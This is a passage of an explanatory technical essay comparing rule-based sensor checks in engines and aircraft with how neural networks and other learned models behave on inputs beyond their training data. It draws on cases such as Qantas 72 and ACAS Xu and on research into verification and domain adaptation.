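Tightening the threshold from 9 °C to 6 °C catches 14 more faulty sensors and adds about 4,300 false alarms. At 6 °C, only about one alarm in 50 is real, because working sensors are much more common than faulty ones. The same trade-off applies to thresholds on the scores that learned systems calculate.

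More evidence can reduce both kinds of error. If the controller uses the 6 °C threshold but requires the check to fail on two starts in a row, there are about 207 false alarms and four or five missed faults, fewer of each than with the 9 °C threshold. This assumes errors on different mornings are independent, but a car that always stands in the morning sun could fail twice for the same harmless reason.

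Waiting to confirm a fault can also leave a faulty unit in use. The computers on Qantas 72 rejected a unit only after its angle reading had been wrong for more than a second, which kept them from rejecting working units over brief disturbances. Each spike lasted less than a second, so unit 1 remained in use. A shorter limit would have rejected it sooner, but would also have rejected more working units for the rest of a flight.

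In some conditions, working and faulty parts look so similar that no threshold separates them well. On a very cold day, for instance, a healthy engine may warm up as slowly as one with a faulty thermostat. California therefore lets manufacturers seek the exemptions mentioned earlier, below 20 °F or above 8,000 feet, if they can show that monitoring would be unreliable there. A fault that appears only in those conditions may then go undetected.

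California also sets a minimum for how often monitors must run, but it doesn't ensure that every monitor runs in cold weather. Under the California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Regulation Order, OBD II Regulation* (2021), many monitors must reach a ratio of 0.336, or roughly one completed check for every three qualifying trips. For some temperature sensor checks on plug-in hybrids, a trip qualifies only if the air and the starting coolant temperature are both between 40 and 95 °F (4.4 and 35 °C). A car driven only in freezing weather would add no qualifying trips all winter, so the ratio would not show whether the check ever ran.

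The count depends on sensors. If the system detects a fault in a part it uses to decide whether a trip qualifies, it must stop counting for the affected monitors within ten seconds.

### Correcting the rule

Engineers can reply that failures like these are at least traceable. Someone wrote the rule that went wrong, so investigators can find it, reproduce the error and change the rule.

After Qantas Flight 72, Airbus found the faulty step and removed the 1.2-second rule from the software. It also added a check that rejects a unit whose angle readings keep jumping. A review of the rules for other measurements found several more weaknesses, none of which the ATSB considered significant. Before the new software was ready, Airbus told pilots how to switch off a unit that showed signs of this failure. When the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off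 the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

Despite extensive tests, the investigators never established exactly what had gone wrong inside the unit that produced the spikes. They suspected a rare weakness in the hardware, and the manufacturer could only improve the unit's ability to detect the problem. Airbus had introduced the faulty rule in the flight control computers as a correction after the 1991 test flight. The fault went unnoticed for about 16 years, until a unit happened to produce spikes with the timing that exposed it.

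Investigators clearly identified the cause of the Ariane failure and reproduced it in simulations. Protecting one conversion would have prevented it. But the same assumption about Ariane 4 could have caused problems elsewhere in the software, so testing the units on Ariane 5's own trajectory was the more useful correction. In the ozone case, NASA could correct its results because it had kept the flagged measurements. Changing the 180-unit limit would have reduced the number of flagged measurements but would not have corrected the South Pole station's false figures.

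The reply is weakest for flight 888T, because the vote worked as designed and no change to its threshold could have shown which sensors were right. Preventing a similar accident requires protecting the sensors during washing or comparing the angle of attack with other measurements. Engineers can write rules for both, but only once they realise that two sensors can freeze at the same angle.

Such problems are much harder to find before an accident than to trace afterwards. Airbus told the ATSB that it was impractical to test every combination of inputs to a flight control system. The ATSB accepted this for the system as a whole, but thought that engineers could reasonably have examined a small change more thoroughly. They would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically tried all types of input in each mode of the new angle-of-attack rule, especially at the moment the 1.2 seconds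 ended.

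## What does a neural network output far from its training data?

An engine controller runs separate code when a reading fails a check, but an ordinary neural network has no such code. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds stored constants called biases, applies a simple function to each result, and repeats this layer by layer. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that the arithmetic is the same for every input. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network's output therefore looks just as fluent for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one.

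### Why a ReLU network becomes linear

A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with one input x computes max(0, wx + b). Its output is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds them up:

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

The graph of f consists of straight pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off. Each unit switches only once, so to the right of the last switching point, the units with positive wᵢ stay on and the others stay off. The graph there is a straight line whose slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on.

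Three units are enough for a rough copy of x² between 0 and 3:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

The function f matches x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its slope between those points rises from 1 to 3 to 5. Beyond 3 the slope stays at 5, so f(10) is 44, while 10² is 100.

A larger network follows the curve more closely. Rocha and colleagues consider one fitted to x² on [−3, 3], whose last piece has a slope of about 6, the slope of x² at 3. Beyond the range, this piece continues as the line 6x − 9. A nearly perfect fit inside the range therefore improves the prediction at x = 10 only from 44 to 51, while the true value is 100. At x = 100 the line gives 591, while the true value is 10,000.

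More data from the same range doesn't help much with extrapolation either. When Rocha and colleagues raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight because the network's bends were better placed, but none of those points showed how the curve continues beyond 3.

Deep ReLU networks with many inputs also become linear far from the origin. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and its output is linear within each one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region and stays there. This happens because a straight path can't return to a convex region it has left, and the number of regions is finite.

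That argument doesn't say how far out the last region begins. Xu and colleagues give a rate in their Theorem 1, for a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss under idealised conditions: the network is infinitely wide, its random initial weights have a certain scale, and training takes infinitely small steps. For any direction v from the origin, and any further step h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β as t → ∞

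where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so the guaranteed error in the slope is ten times smaller at ten times the distance.

Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks of finite width, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each network, they chose 5,000 random directions, computed about 100 outputs along each one from the edge of the training data outward, and fitted a straight line. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfectly straight line. That threshold is less strict than it may seem, because even a parabola would have an R² of about 0.96 over the distance they tested, which was ten times the training range. But their plots also show the outputs straightening close to the edge of the data, so the networks failed to extrapolate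 quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

A ReLU network thus behaves like a look-up table set to linear extension, although no engineer chose that setting.

### Networks that level off

The function tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, so a tanh unit's output barely changes when z is far from zero. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda prove in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) that a tanh network of any fixed depth and width approaches a constant along every direction. They also trained ReLU and tanh networks with 512 hidden units on several functions, using inputs between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the ReLU networks' outputs moved towards plus or minus infinity and the tanh networks' outputs levelled off, so neither kind continued a sine wave.

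The constant can be far from the last training output. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, which are also bounded, to fit x². The largest training output was 9, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The units reach their limits one at a time, and the output keeps rising until they all have.

Predicting a network's behaviour from a single unit is risky. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers (the design behind most language models), is nearly flat on one side and rises on the other. But the GELU network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² kept growing in both directions, because it contained 34 units that rise to the right and 30 that rise to the left. It gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the correct value at both points is 40,000.

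A designer can also bound the output with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten does not change the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analyse infinitely wide networks with ReLU-type units. They show that one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random initial weights, bounded for every training set and every input. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit.

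Ziomek and colleagues tested this on a prediction task about protein structure, training models on proteins with small surface areas and testing them on larger ones. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. All the models scored about 0.6 on small proteins. On large ones, networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50, the standard network 0.31 and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, 0.27. XGBoost's output is also bounded, so bounded outputs alone don't explain the improvement. The researchers caution that a stable prediction can be wrong, because the true trend may continue.

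### Trees and Gaussian processes

Suppose several kinds of model learn x² from examples between −3 and 3. At x = 10, where the right answer is 100, they would give roughly these predictions:

| Model | Behaviour far from the data | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Continues its last slope | 51 |
| Sigmoid network | Levels off | About 20 |
| Tree ensemble | Repeats its value at the edge | Just under 9 |
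| Gaussian process with prior mean 0 | Returns to the prior mean | 0 |

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is above 2.8, and returns the average training output for each input's group. An input of 10 lands in the same group as 2.9. A random forest averages many trees, so each prediction is a weighted average of training outputs and can't fall outside their range, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains. When that paper used earlier years' data to forecast corn yields, a random forest did no better than linear regression.

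The same flatness appears in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), which uses a random forest to predict the sizes of planets outside the solar system. For one planet, the predicted radius stays the same for any star cooler than 4,500 K. In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), where test inputs lay well beyond the training range, an ordinary random forest did worst of the four methods in every scenario. Still, Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, note that a constant prediction can be desirable because it never falls outside the observed range.

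A Gaussian process starts from a prior, which assigns a mean and a standard deviation to the output at every input. The training examples then adjust both, by an amount that depends on a similarity function called a kernel. With many common kernels, such as exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart, similarity falls towards zero as d grows. At x = 10 the nearest training example is 7 away, so its similarity is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and the data have practically no influence. The mean returns to the prior mean and the standard deviation rises to its prior value.

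The Gaussian process has the worst prediction in the table, but it is the only model that also gives an uncertainty estimate. That estimate can also be wrong. If the prior standard deviation is 5, the process assigns about 95% probability to values between −10 and 10, but the true value is 100. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) combines a tree with Gaussian processes. Each final group of the tree has its own Gaussian process, which gradually takes over as inputs move away from that group's training examples.

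Whether a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data also depends on its kernel. Ziomek and colleagues use the fact that the average output of an infinitely wide trained network equals the mean of a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For ReLU networks without layer normalisation, this kernel grows with the size of the input, so the output can grow too.

### Why classifiers become confident far away

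A classifier computes a score f for each class and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of class k = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fᵣ)

The largest of these probabilities is called the confidence. Hein and colleagues consider multiplying an input x by an ever larger number α, and show that once αx has entered its last linear region, every score is a straight-line function of α. Unless two classes have the same slope, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%.

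Suppose the gap between the scores of two classes is 0.5α. The confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but it only increases the α needed to reach the same confidence.

The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the outer regions, which is almost always true of a trained network. It then holds for almost every starting input, including pure noise. Hein and colleagues took random noise images and searched for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10's photographs.

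They then tried to prevent this by training networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including noise adjusted to raise the network's confidence. The median α rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A different design, the radial basis function network, avoids the problem because its scores depend on similarity to the training examples, so it assigns nearly equal probabilities to the classes when an input is far from all of those examples.

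Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so a valid image can't be scaled without limit. Their ordinary networks were less confident on valid but unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The MNIST network's average confidence was 99% on digits and 49% on greyscale photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's was 95% on photographs like those it was trained on and 80% on pictures of house numbers.

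### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this fall in confidence is part of a wider pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the average training loss when the input is ignored:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

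Here L is the loss and the yᵢ are the N training outputs. For squared loss, f* is the average training output. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, f* is the frequency of each class, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. For the third loss Kang and colleagues used, which is for models that predict both a mean and a spread, f* is the mean and spread of all the training outputs.

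The researchers trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar data, such as sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces and reviews by different customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the models' predictions generally came to the constant. Models that predict a spread predicted a larger one as the data became less familiar, so the pattern isn't just outputs shrinking towards zero.

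The result for customer reviews is weaker evidence than the others. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that were misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes anyway. The drift can also stop well short of the constant solution. The CIFAR-10 network tested by Hein and colleagues still had 80% confidence on house numbers, compared with 10% for the constant solution.

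Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens inside the network. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called features, multiplies them by its weights and adds its biases. Training tends to align the weights with the features that training inputs produce. For example, one unit might compute

2 × (first feature) + 0 × (second feature) + 0.5

A training input with features (3, 0.2) gives 6.5. An unfamiliar input with features (0.2, 3) is just as large but gives only 0.9, more than half of which is the bias. The loss of signal accumulates over the later layers, until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues computed what their networks would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They also prove a version of the shrinking effect for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks.

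Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial digits, which are altered on purpose to cause a wrong answer, produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding scattered extreme pixels moved them away, towards older ages. They suggest that the model may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They can't fully explain when predictions drift towards the constant.

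### Using the drift to make cautious decisions

A designer can choose the loss so that the constant solution is a safe action. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a system earns +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared loss to predict the reward of each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is

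0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that outputs the constant solution abstains. On familiar inputs, naming a class earns more on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 80%.

In tests on four datasets, the reward-predicting system abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained on the same task almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the best answer for a training image whose class is known. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the reward-predicting system's advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. A harder test would compare it with a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%. Kang and colleagues say their method probably isn't the best available.

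### Scaling an input and replacing it

Hein's and Kang's results concern different changes to the input, which is why they can seem to conflict. Suppose a network has two equally common classes, and the gap between their scores is roughly α × s, where α is the scale of the image and s measures how well its features match the network's weights. A familiar image with α = 1 and s = 5 gets 99.3% confidence. Corrupting the image might reduce s to 0.5, which lowers the confidence to 62%, fairly close to the constant solution of 50%. Multiplying the corrupted image by 10 brings the confidence back to 99.3%. Hein's theorem is about increasing α without limit, while most of Kang's experiments involved replacing or corrupting images in ways that reduced s.

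The type of input therefore matters, because a camera can't send a pixel ten times brighter than its maximum, but a price or a speed can be ten times larger than any in the training data. Rocha and colleagues expect outputs to grow without limit mainly in networks that have few inputs, predict an unbounded number and use no normalisation. The drift doesn't seem to require normalisation, though, since Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in networks with and without it.

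Networks can also be highly confident when every pixel is within the valid range. Hein and colleagues clipped the pixels in their scaled noise images to that range, and ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98% of the images. They had chosen the scaling to produce high confidence, so these images aren't typical, but they show that the drift is only a tendency.

A drift towards the average can be harder to notice than unlimited growth because, as Rocha and colleagues point out, a plausible, middling value looks less suspicious than one that is obviously too large.

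### Same training data, different answers

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. On familiar data, the seed matters little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths. Among those trained longest, the network that did best on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half, so its apparent advantage was luck.

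Outside the support of the training data, a network's output can depend heavily on its random seed. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small ReLU networks that differed only in their seeds. The training data contained two inputs, 0 and 1, each with its own class. All the networks classified both correctly, but their predictions varied widely for inputs between 0 and 1, which are inside the convex hull of the data but outside its support. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, which spread them into the gap, made the networks much more consistent.

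Larger models show similar differences between training runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image models learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Every run of a given model started from the same pretrained weights, so only the order of the training examples varied. For the two models that generalised best, most runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one run in five of one model and two in five of the other did much worse on all three. *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022) reports ten training runs of a transformer on problems with small numbers. The unfamiliar problems it could solve differed from seed to seed.

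Shen and Meinshausen suggest estimating uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions disagree. But networks can agree on a wrong answer. ReLU networks that fit x² closely up to x = 3 usually all end with a slope near 6, so they all predict about 51 at x = 10. Rocha and colleagues found a similar problem with a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Far from the training data, their groups of networks were confidently wrong even where the correct rule, once identified from the training data, gives a definite answer.

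## How do a rule table and a learned model differ on the same reading?

A look-up table and a network built from the same measurements usually give similar answers for readings within the range of those measurements. Outside that range, their answers can be far apart, and which one is better depends on why the reading is unusual.

### One reading, three answers

Suppose a controller multiplies the normal amount of fuel by a number that depends on the coolant temperature. The figures here are invented. The multiplier is 1.0 at 80 °C and rises to 1.5 at −30 °C, the coldest temperature the engineers measured. The slope at −30 °C is −0.008 per degree, so each further degree of cold adds 0.008 to the multiplier.

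The sensor now reads −60 °C. A ReLU network continues its last slope beyond the data, so it gives

1.5 + 30 × 0.008 = 1.74

A table that clips its input gives 1.5, its value at −30 °C. A controller with Toyota's limits rejects the reading, substitutes 80 °C and gives 1.0.

The right multiplier is about 1.0 if the wire has broken on a warm engine, but it might be 1.8 if the engine really is at −60 °C.

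| Policy | Multiplier | Broken wire, warm engine (needs 1.0) | Engine really at −60 °C (needs 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with linear extension | 1.74 | 74% too much fuel | 3% too little |
| Table with clipping | 1.5 | 50% too much | 17% too little |
| Range check with substitute | 1.0 | Correct | 44% too little |

The network does best in the last column only because the engine's fuel requirement keeps rising. If it levelled off at 1.55, the network would give 12% too much fuel and the clipped table 3% too little.

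A policy that uses only this reading has to give one multiplier for both cases. The one with the smallest worst-case percentage error is about 1.29, which is 29% too much for the warm engine and 29% too little for the cold one. An engineer who wanted the smallest average squared error would choose

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 1.8

where p is the probability that a reading of −60 °C comes from a broken wire. In Portugal, p is practically 1, so the substitute value is the right choice. On a winter night in eastern Siberia, p might be 0.5. The formula then gives 1.4, which is a poor multiplier for either engine.

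### Adding the air temperature

A second sensor can separate most of these cases. If the intake air is at 20 °C, the coolant can't be at −60 °C, so the controller should use 1.0. If the air is at −58 °C after a night outdoors, the coolant reading is probably correct, and the controller can use the network's 1.74.

This rule fails if the coolant sensor's wire breaks on a warm engine while the air is at −55 °C, because the two sensors' readings are then close. Earlier coolant readings help reveal the fault, since coolant can't fall from 88 °C to −60 °C in a second.

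Giving the network the air temperature as a second input doesn't provide the same protection. In recordings of cold starts, the coolant and the air are at nearly the same temperature, so a network that uses the coolant temperature alone and one that averages the two would both fit the data. With a broken wire and air at 20 °C, the first would give 1.74, while the second would use an average of −20 °C and give about 1.42. Training on examples of broken wires could correct this, but someone would have to think of including them, just as someone has to think of writing a rule.

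### A collision-avoidance system in two forms

Researchers have studied the same policy for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, both as tables and as neural networks, so the two can be compared. The horizontal part of the system advises the aircraft to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The advice depends on seven inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

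The original version is a table with a score for each of the five advisories in each of 120 million situations. Its designers calculated the scores by dynamic programming, which works out the long-run penalty for each advisory from the situations that could follow it. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the table and chooses the advisory with the best score. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

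In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a ReLU network to reproduce the scores. The network replaces the table's 600 million numbers with 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes. The best two scores are often close together, so a small error can change the advice. With ordinary squared loss, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Increasing the penalty for errors that could change the choice raised this to 90–94%. Across all situations, including the many that need no turn, the network's advice differed from the table's about 2% of the time.

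In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the estimated chance of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. The network is a copy of the table, but it may have done better because it doesn't round its inputs. In one encounter, the network advised a turn slightly earlier than the table did, which was enough to avoid the intruder.

The single network was much slower than the table, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced it with 45 small ones, and the advantage disappeared. The first set did worse than an updated table, with a rate of 1.85 in 10,000 against the table's 1.47. After changes to the training, the rate was 1.45, practically the same as the table's.

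Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the small networks with tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of the situations where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where the tables advised a turn. Some of this gap may be because the networks learned from an early prototype, while these tables are larger, with about 450 million situations.

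Boniol and colleagues also found a way to store the tables' decisions exactly by merging repeated parts, which reduced each of five tables from 944 megabytes to less than 3. This smaller size removes much of the original reason for using networks, at least when there is only one intruder. With several, the system needs the scores, which this method doesn't keep.

### What formal verification established

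Simulations can test only some of the inputs to a network. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead tried to prove statements about whole ranges of inputs to the 45 networks. One statement is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast.

Their program searches for an input that makes the statement false. For any one pattern of ReLU units switched on and off, the network is linear, so a standard method called linear programming can determine whether such an input exists. Each network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, but the program can rule out large groups of them at once.

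Seven of ten statements held on every network for which the program finished, and the program ran out of time on an eighth. Another failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged those failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The last failed because of a real error, an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table. These statements remain a standard test of verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows 116 seconds for each check of a statement on a network, although some of these checks originally took days.

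Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten statements also fail on at least one of the five tables. For example, two tables sometimes advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. But the statement that exposed the network's error holds on the corresponding table, so the compression introduced that error.

Even if all ten statements held, the aircraft could still collide, because each turn changes the next input. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the statements sanity checks. They proved that a simplified system inspired by ACAS Xu keeps two aircraft apart when both fly at fixed speeds. For their first networks, the proof held only if both aircraft followed the assumed turn rates exactly. Networks retrained to give more alerts remained safe when the turn rates were off by up to 0.2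 degrees per second. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no such proof yet covered every starting position for the ACAS Xu networks.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the prototype networks cannot be proved safe. Their program usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same height, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight. In one encounter, the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

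Bak and Tran proved safety for one version of the system, with the unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This version rounds its inputs to a grid before they reach the network, which in effect turns the network back into a table with a finite number of inputs to check.

Many of these errors occur inside the range of the training data, so they aren't failures of extrapolation. Bak and Tran's tests don't show whether the original table would have avoided the same collisions.

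### At the edge of the input range

The networks' training data end at a distance of 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles. If the system received a reading of an intruder at 80,000 feet, a table that rounds to the nearest entry would use its outermost one, which amounts to clipping the distance. A network without a check would probably extend all five scores along straight lines, and their order could change.

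Suppose lower scores are better, and at the edge "clear of conflict" scores 10 and a weak left turn scores 40. If the first score rises by 2 for every further 1,000 feet and the second falls by 1, they are equal at 70,760 feet. At 80,000 feet, the network would advise an unnecessary turn. (These scores are invented.)

In practice, a range check prevents this. According to Bak and Tran, the system always gives "clear of conflict" beyond 60,760 feet. The files that store the networks also list the lowest and highest training value of each input, so a program can keep inputs within those limits.

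"Clear of conflict" is a sensible fallback for a distant aircraft, but it delays the first turn. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the intruder started out of range. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the unmanned aircraft was flying too slowly to avoid it. They suggest extending the range, which would probably require retraining the networks.

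Verification could also cover distances beyond the training range, because it works from the network's formula, not from examples. But someone would first have to decide which advice is acceptable there. Most of the statements that Katz and colleagues tested limit distance to 62,000 feet or less.

The intruder's direction can also cause trouble at the edge of its range. An intruder directly behind the aircraft is at both −180° and 180°, so a slight movement can make the input jump from one end of the range to the other. In another of the collisions, the input jumped this way a few seconds before impact, and the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. A range check would not have caught the jump, because both values are valid.

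### Giving the network the same check

Most of the difference in the fuel example comes from the range check, which engineers can use with either system. If they put Toyota's check in front of the fuel network, the network will receive 80 °C instead of −60 °C and give 1.0. If they clip its input at −30 °C, it will give 1.5, as the table does. For temperatures, pressures and distances, it is therefore unfair to compare a controller that has a range check with a network that has none.

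A set of range checks accepts every combination of values within its limits, so it catches all unfamiliar inputs only if the training data cover all those combinations. The ACAS Xu networks nearly meet this condition because they learned from a table that covers the whole range of distances, angles and speeds. Engine recordings don't cover every combination of throttle and airflow, but engineers can add a check that the two values are plausible together.

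Neither kind of check works well for images. Each pixel in a typical greyscale image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and all of those values are valid, so every possible image passes the range checks. That includes random noise, which ordinary networks can be highly confident about. It also includes a photograph whose pixels have been shuffled, which has the same values as the original but is no longer recognisable.

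A training set also can't cover every combination of input values. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images, and the training set has 60,000.

A plausibility check could reject random noise, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. But the same check would accept a chest X-ray sent to a network trained to recognise animals, because neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are similar too. To reject the X-ray, engineers would need a rule for what photographs of animals have in common across thousands of pixels. They use learned models for images largely because nobody knows how to write such rules.

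The same problem arises with text. A bank might train a model to sort customer complaints by department, then receive a complaint written as a poem, or a recipe pasted in by mistake. Every character is valid and every word may be in the dictionary, so a check on characters, words or length would accept both.

Simple checks are still useful for detecting a covered camera lens, a damaged file or garbled characters. They can't detect that a clear picture shows something new to the model, because nothing has gone wrong with the measurement. Detecting that requires a test based on the training data as a whole, and this test can also make mistakes.

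## When can a learned model extrapolate correctly?

A learned model can extrapolate correctly if its design or training builds in a correct assumption about how the relationship between inputs and outputs continues beyond the training data. Researchers have proved in several forms that the data alone can't supply this assumption. They have also proved that particular assumptions are sufficient, some of them fairly weak.

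### Why the data can't choose

As in the cold-start example, functions that agree on the training data have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. If a function f fits a set of examples between −π and π, for instance, so does

f(x) + c × max(0, |x| − π)³

because the extra term is zero throughout that range. Each value of c gives a different function outside the range, so whatever leads the model to one of them must come from somewhere other than the data.

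One reply is that these alternatives are contrived, since the extra term switches on exactly where the data end. A preference for simple functions would rule them out. But real data are finite and noisy, and two simple functions can be almost equal over the whole training range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use the example of sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

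T(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the two differ by at most 0.007. At x = 2π the sine is 0, while the polynomial is

6.28 − 41.34 + 81.61 − 76.71 + 42.06 = 11.90

and at 3π it is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any test could tell two such functions apart using the training data. Suppose there are n examples, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the functions is ε. Then for at least one of the two functions, the test gives the right answer with a probability of at most

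Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.00145 if the inputs are spread evenly. With σ = 0.1 and 100 examples, the limit is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. Raising it to 95% would take about 51,000 examples. Without noise the limit disappears, because one exact measurement near π would settle the question if these were the only two candidates.

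### Unlabelled data from the new conditions

Sometimes a designer has inputs from the new conditions but not the correct outputs for them. For example, a car maker might have temperature readings from Siberia but no record of which injection times worked there. Using such inputs to adapt a model is called domain adaptation.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that extrapolation can fail for every possible learning method. In a simplified version of the paper's construction, a model learns from odd numbers, all labeled 0, and must then classify even numbers. The even numbers might all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1, and the training data fit both possibilities. A classifier that gets 80% of the even numbers right in one case gets only 20% right in the other, so every learner has an error of at least 50% in at least one case.

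The example satisfies covariate shift because no number's label changes. If the numbers are packed closely together, the two sets of inputs also look nearly identical by a standard measure, which compares how much probability each distribution puts in any interval. So covariate shift and similar inputs together aren't enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift also isn't enough when combined with the assumption that one simple classifier would do well in both the old and the new conditions. An earlier paper had shown that this assumption and similar inputs are enough together, even without covariate shift.

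They also show that reweighting can increase the error. In some pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs greatly reduces the error in one task and greatly increases it in the other.

These are worst-case results for learners that never see a correct output from the new conditions. In practice, labels rarely alternate between neighbouring numbers, so an engineer would reasonably guess that 6 has the same label as 5 and 7. But that guess relies on smoothness, an assumption that covariate shift doesn't include. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled.

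### How much an assumption settles

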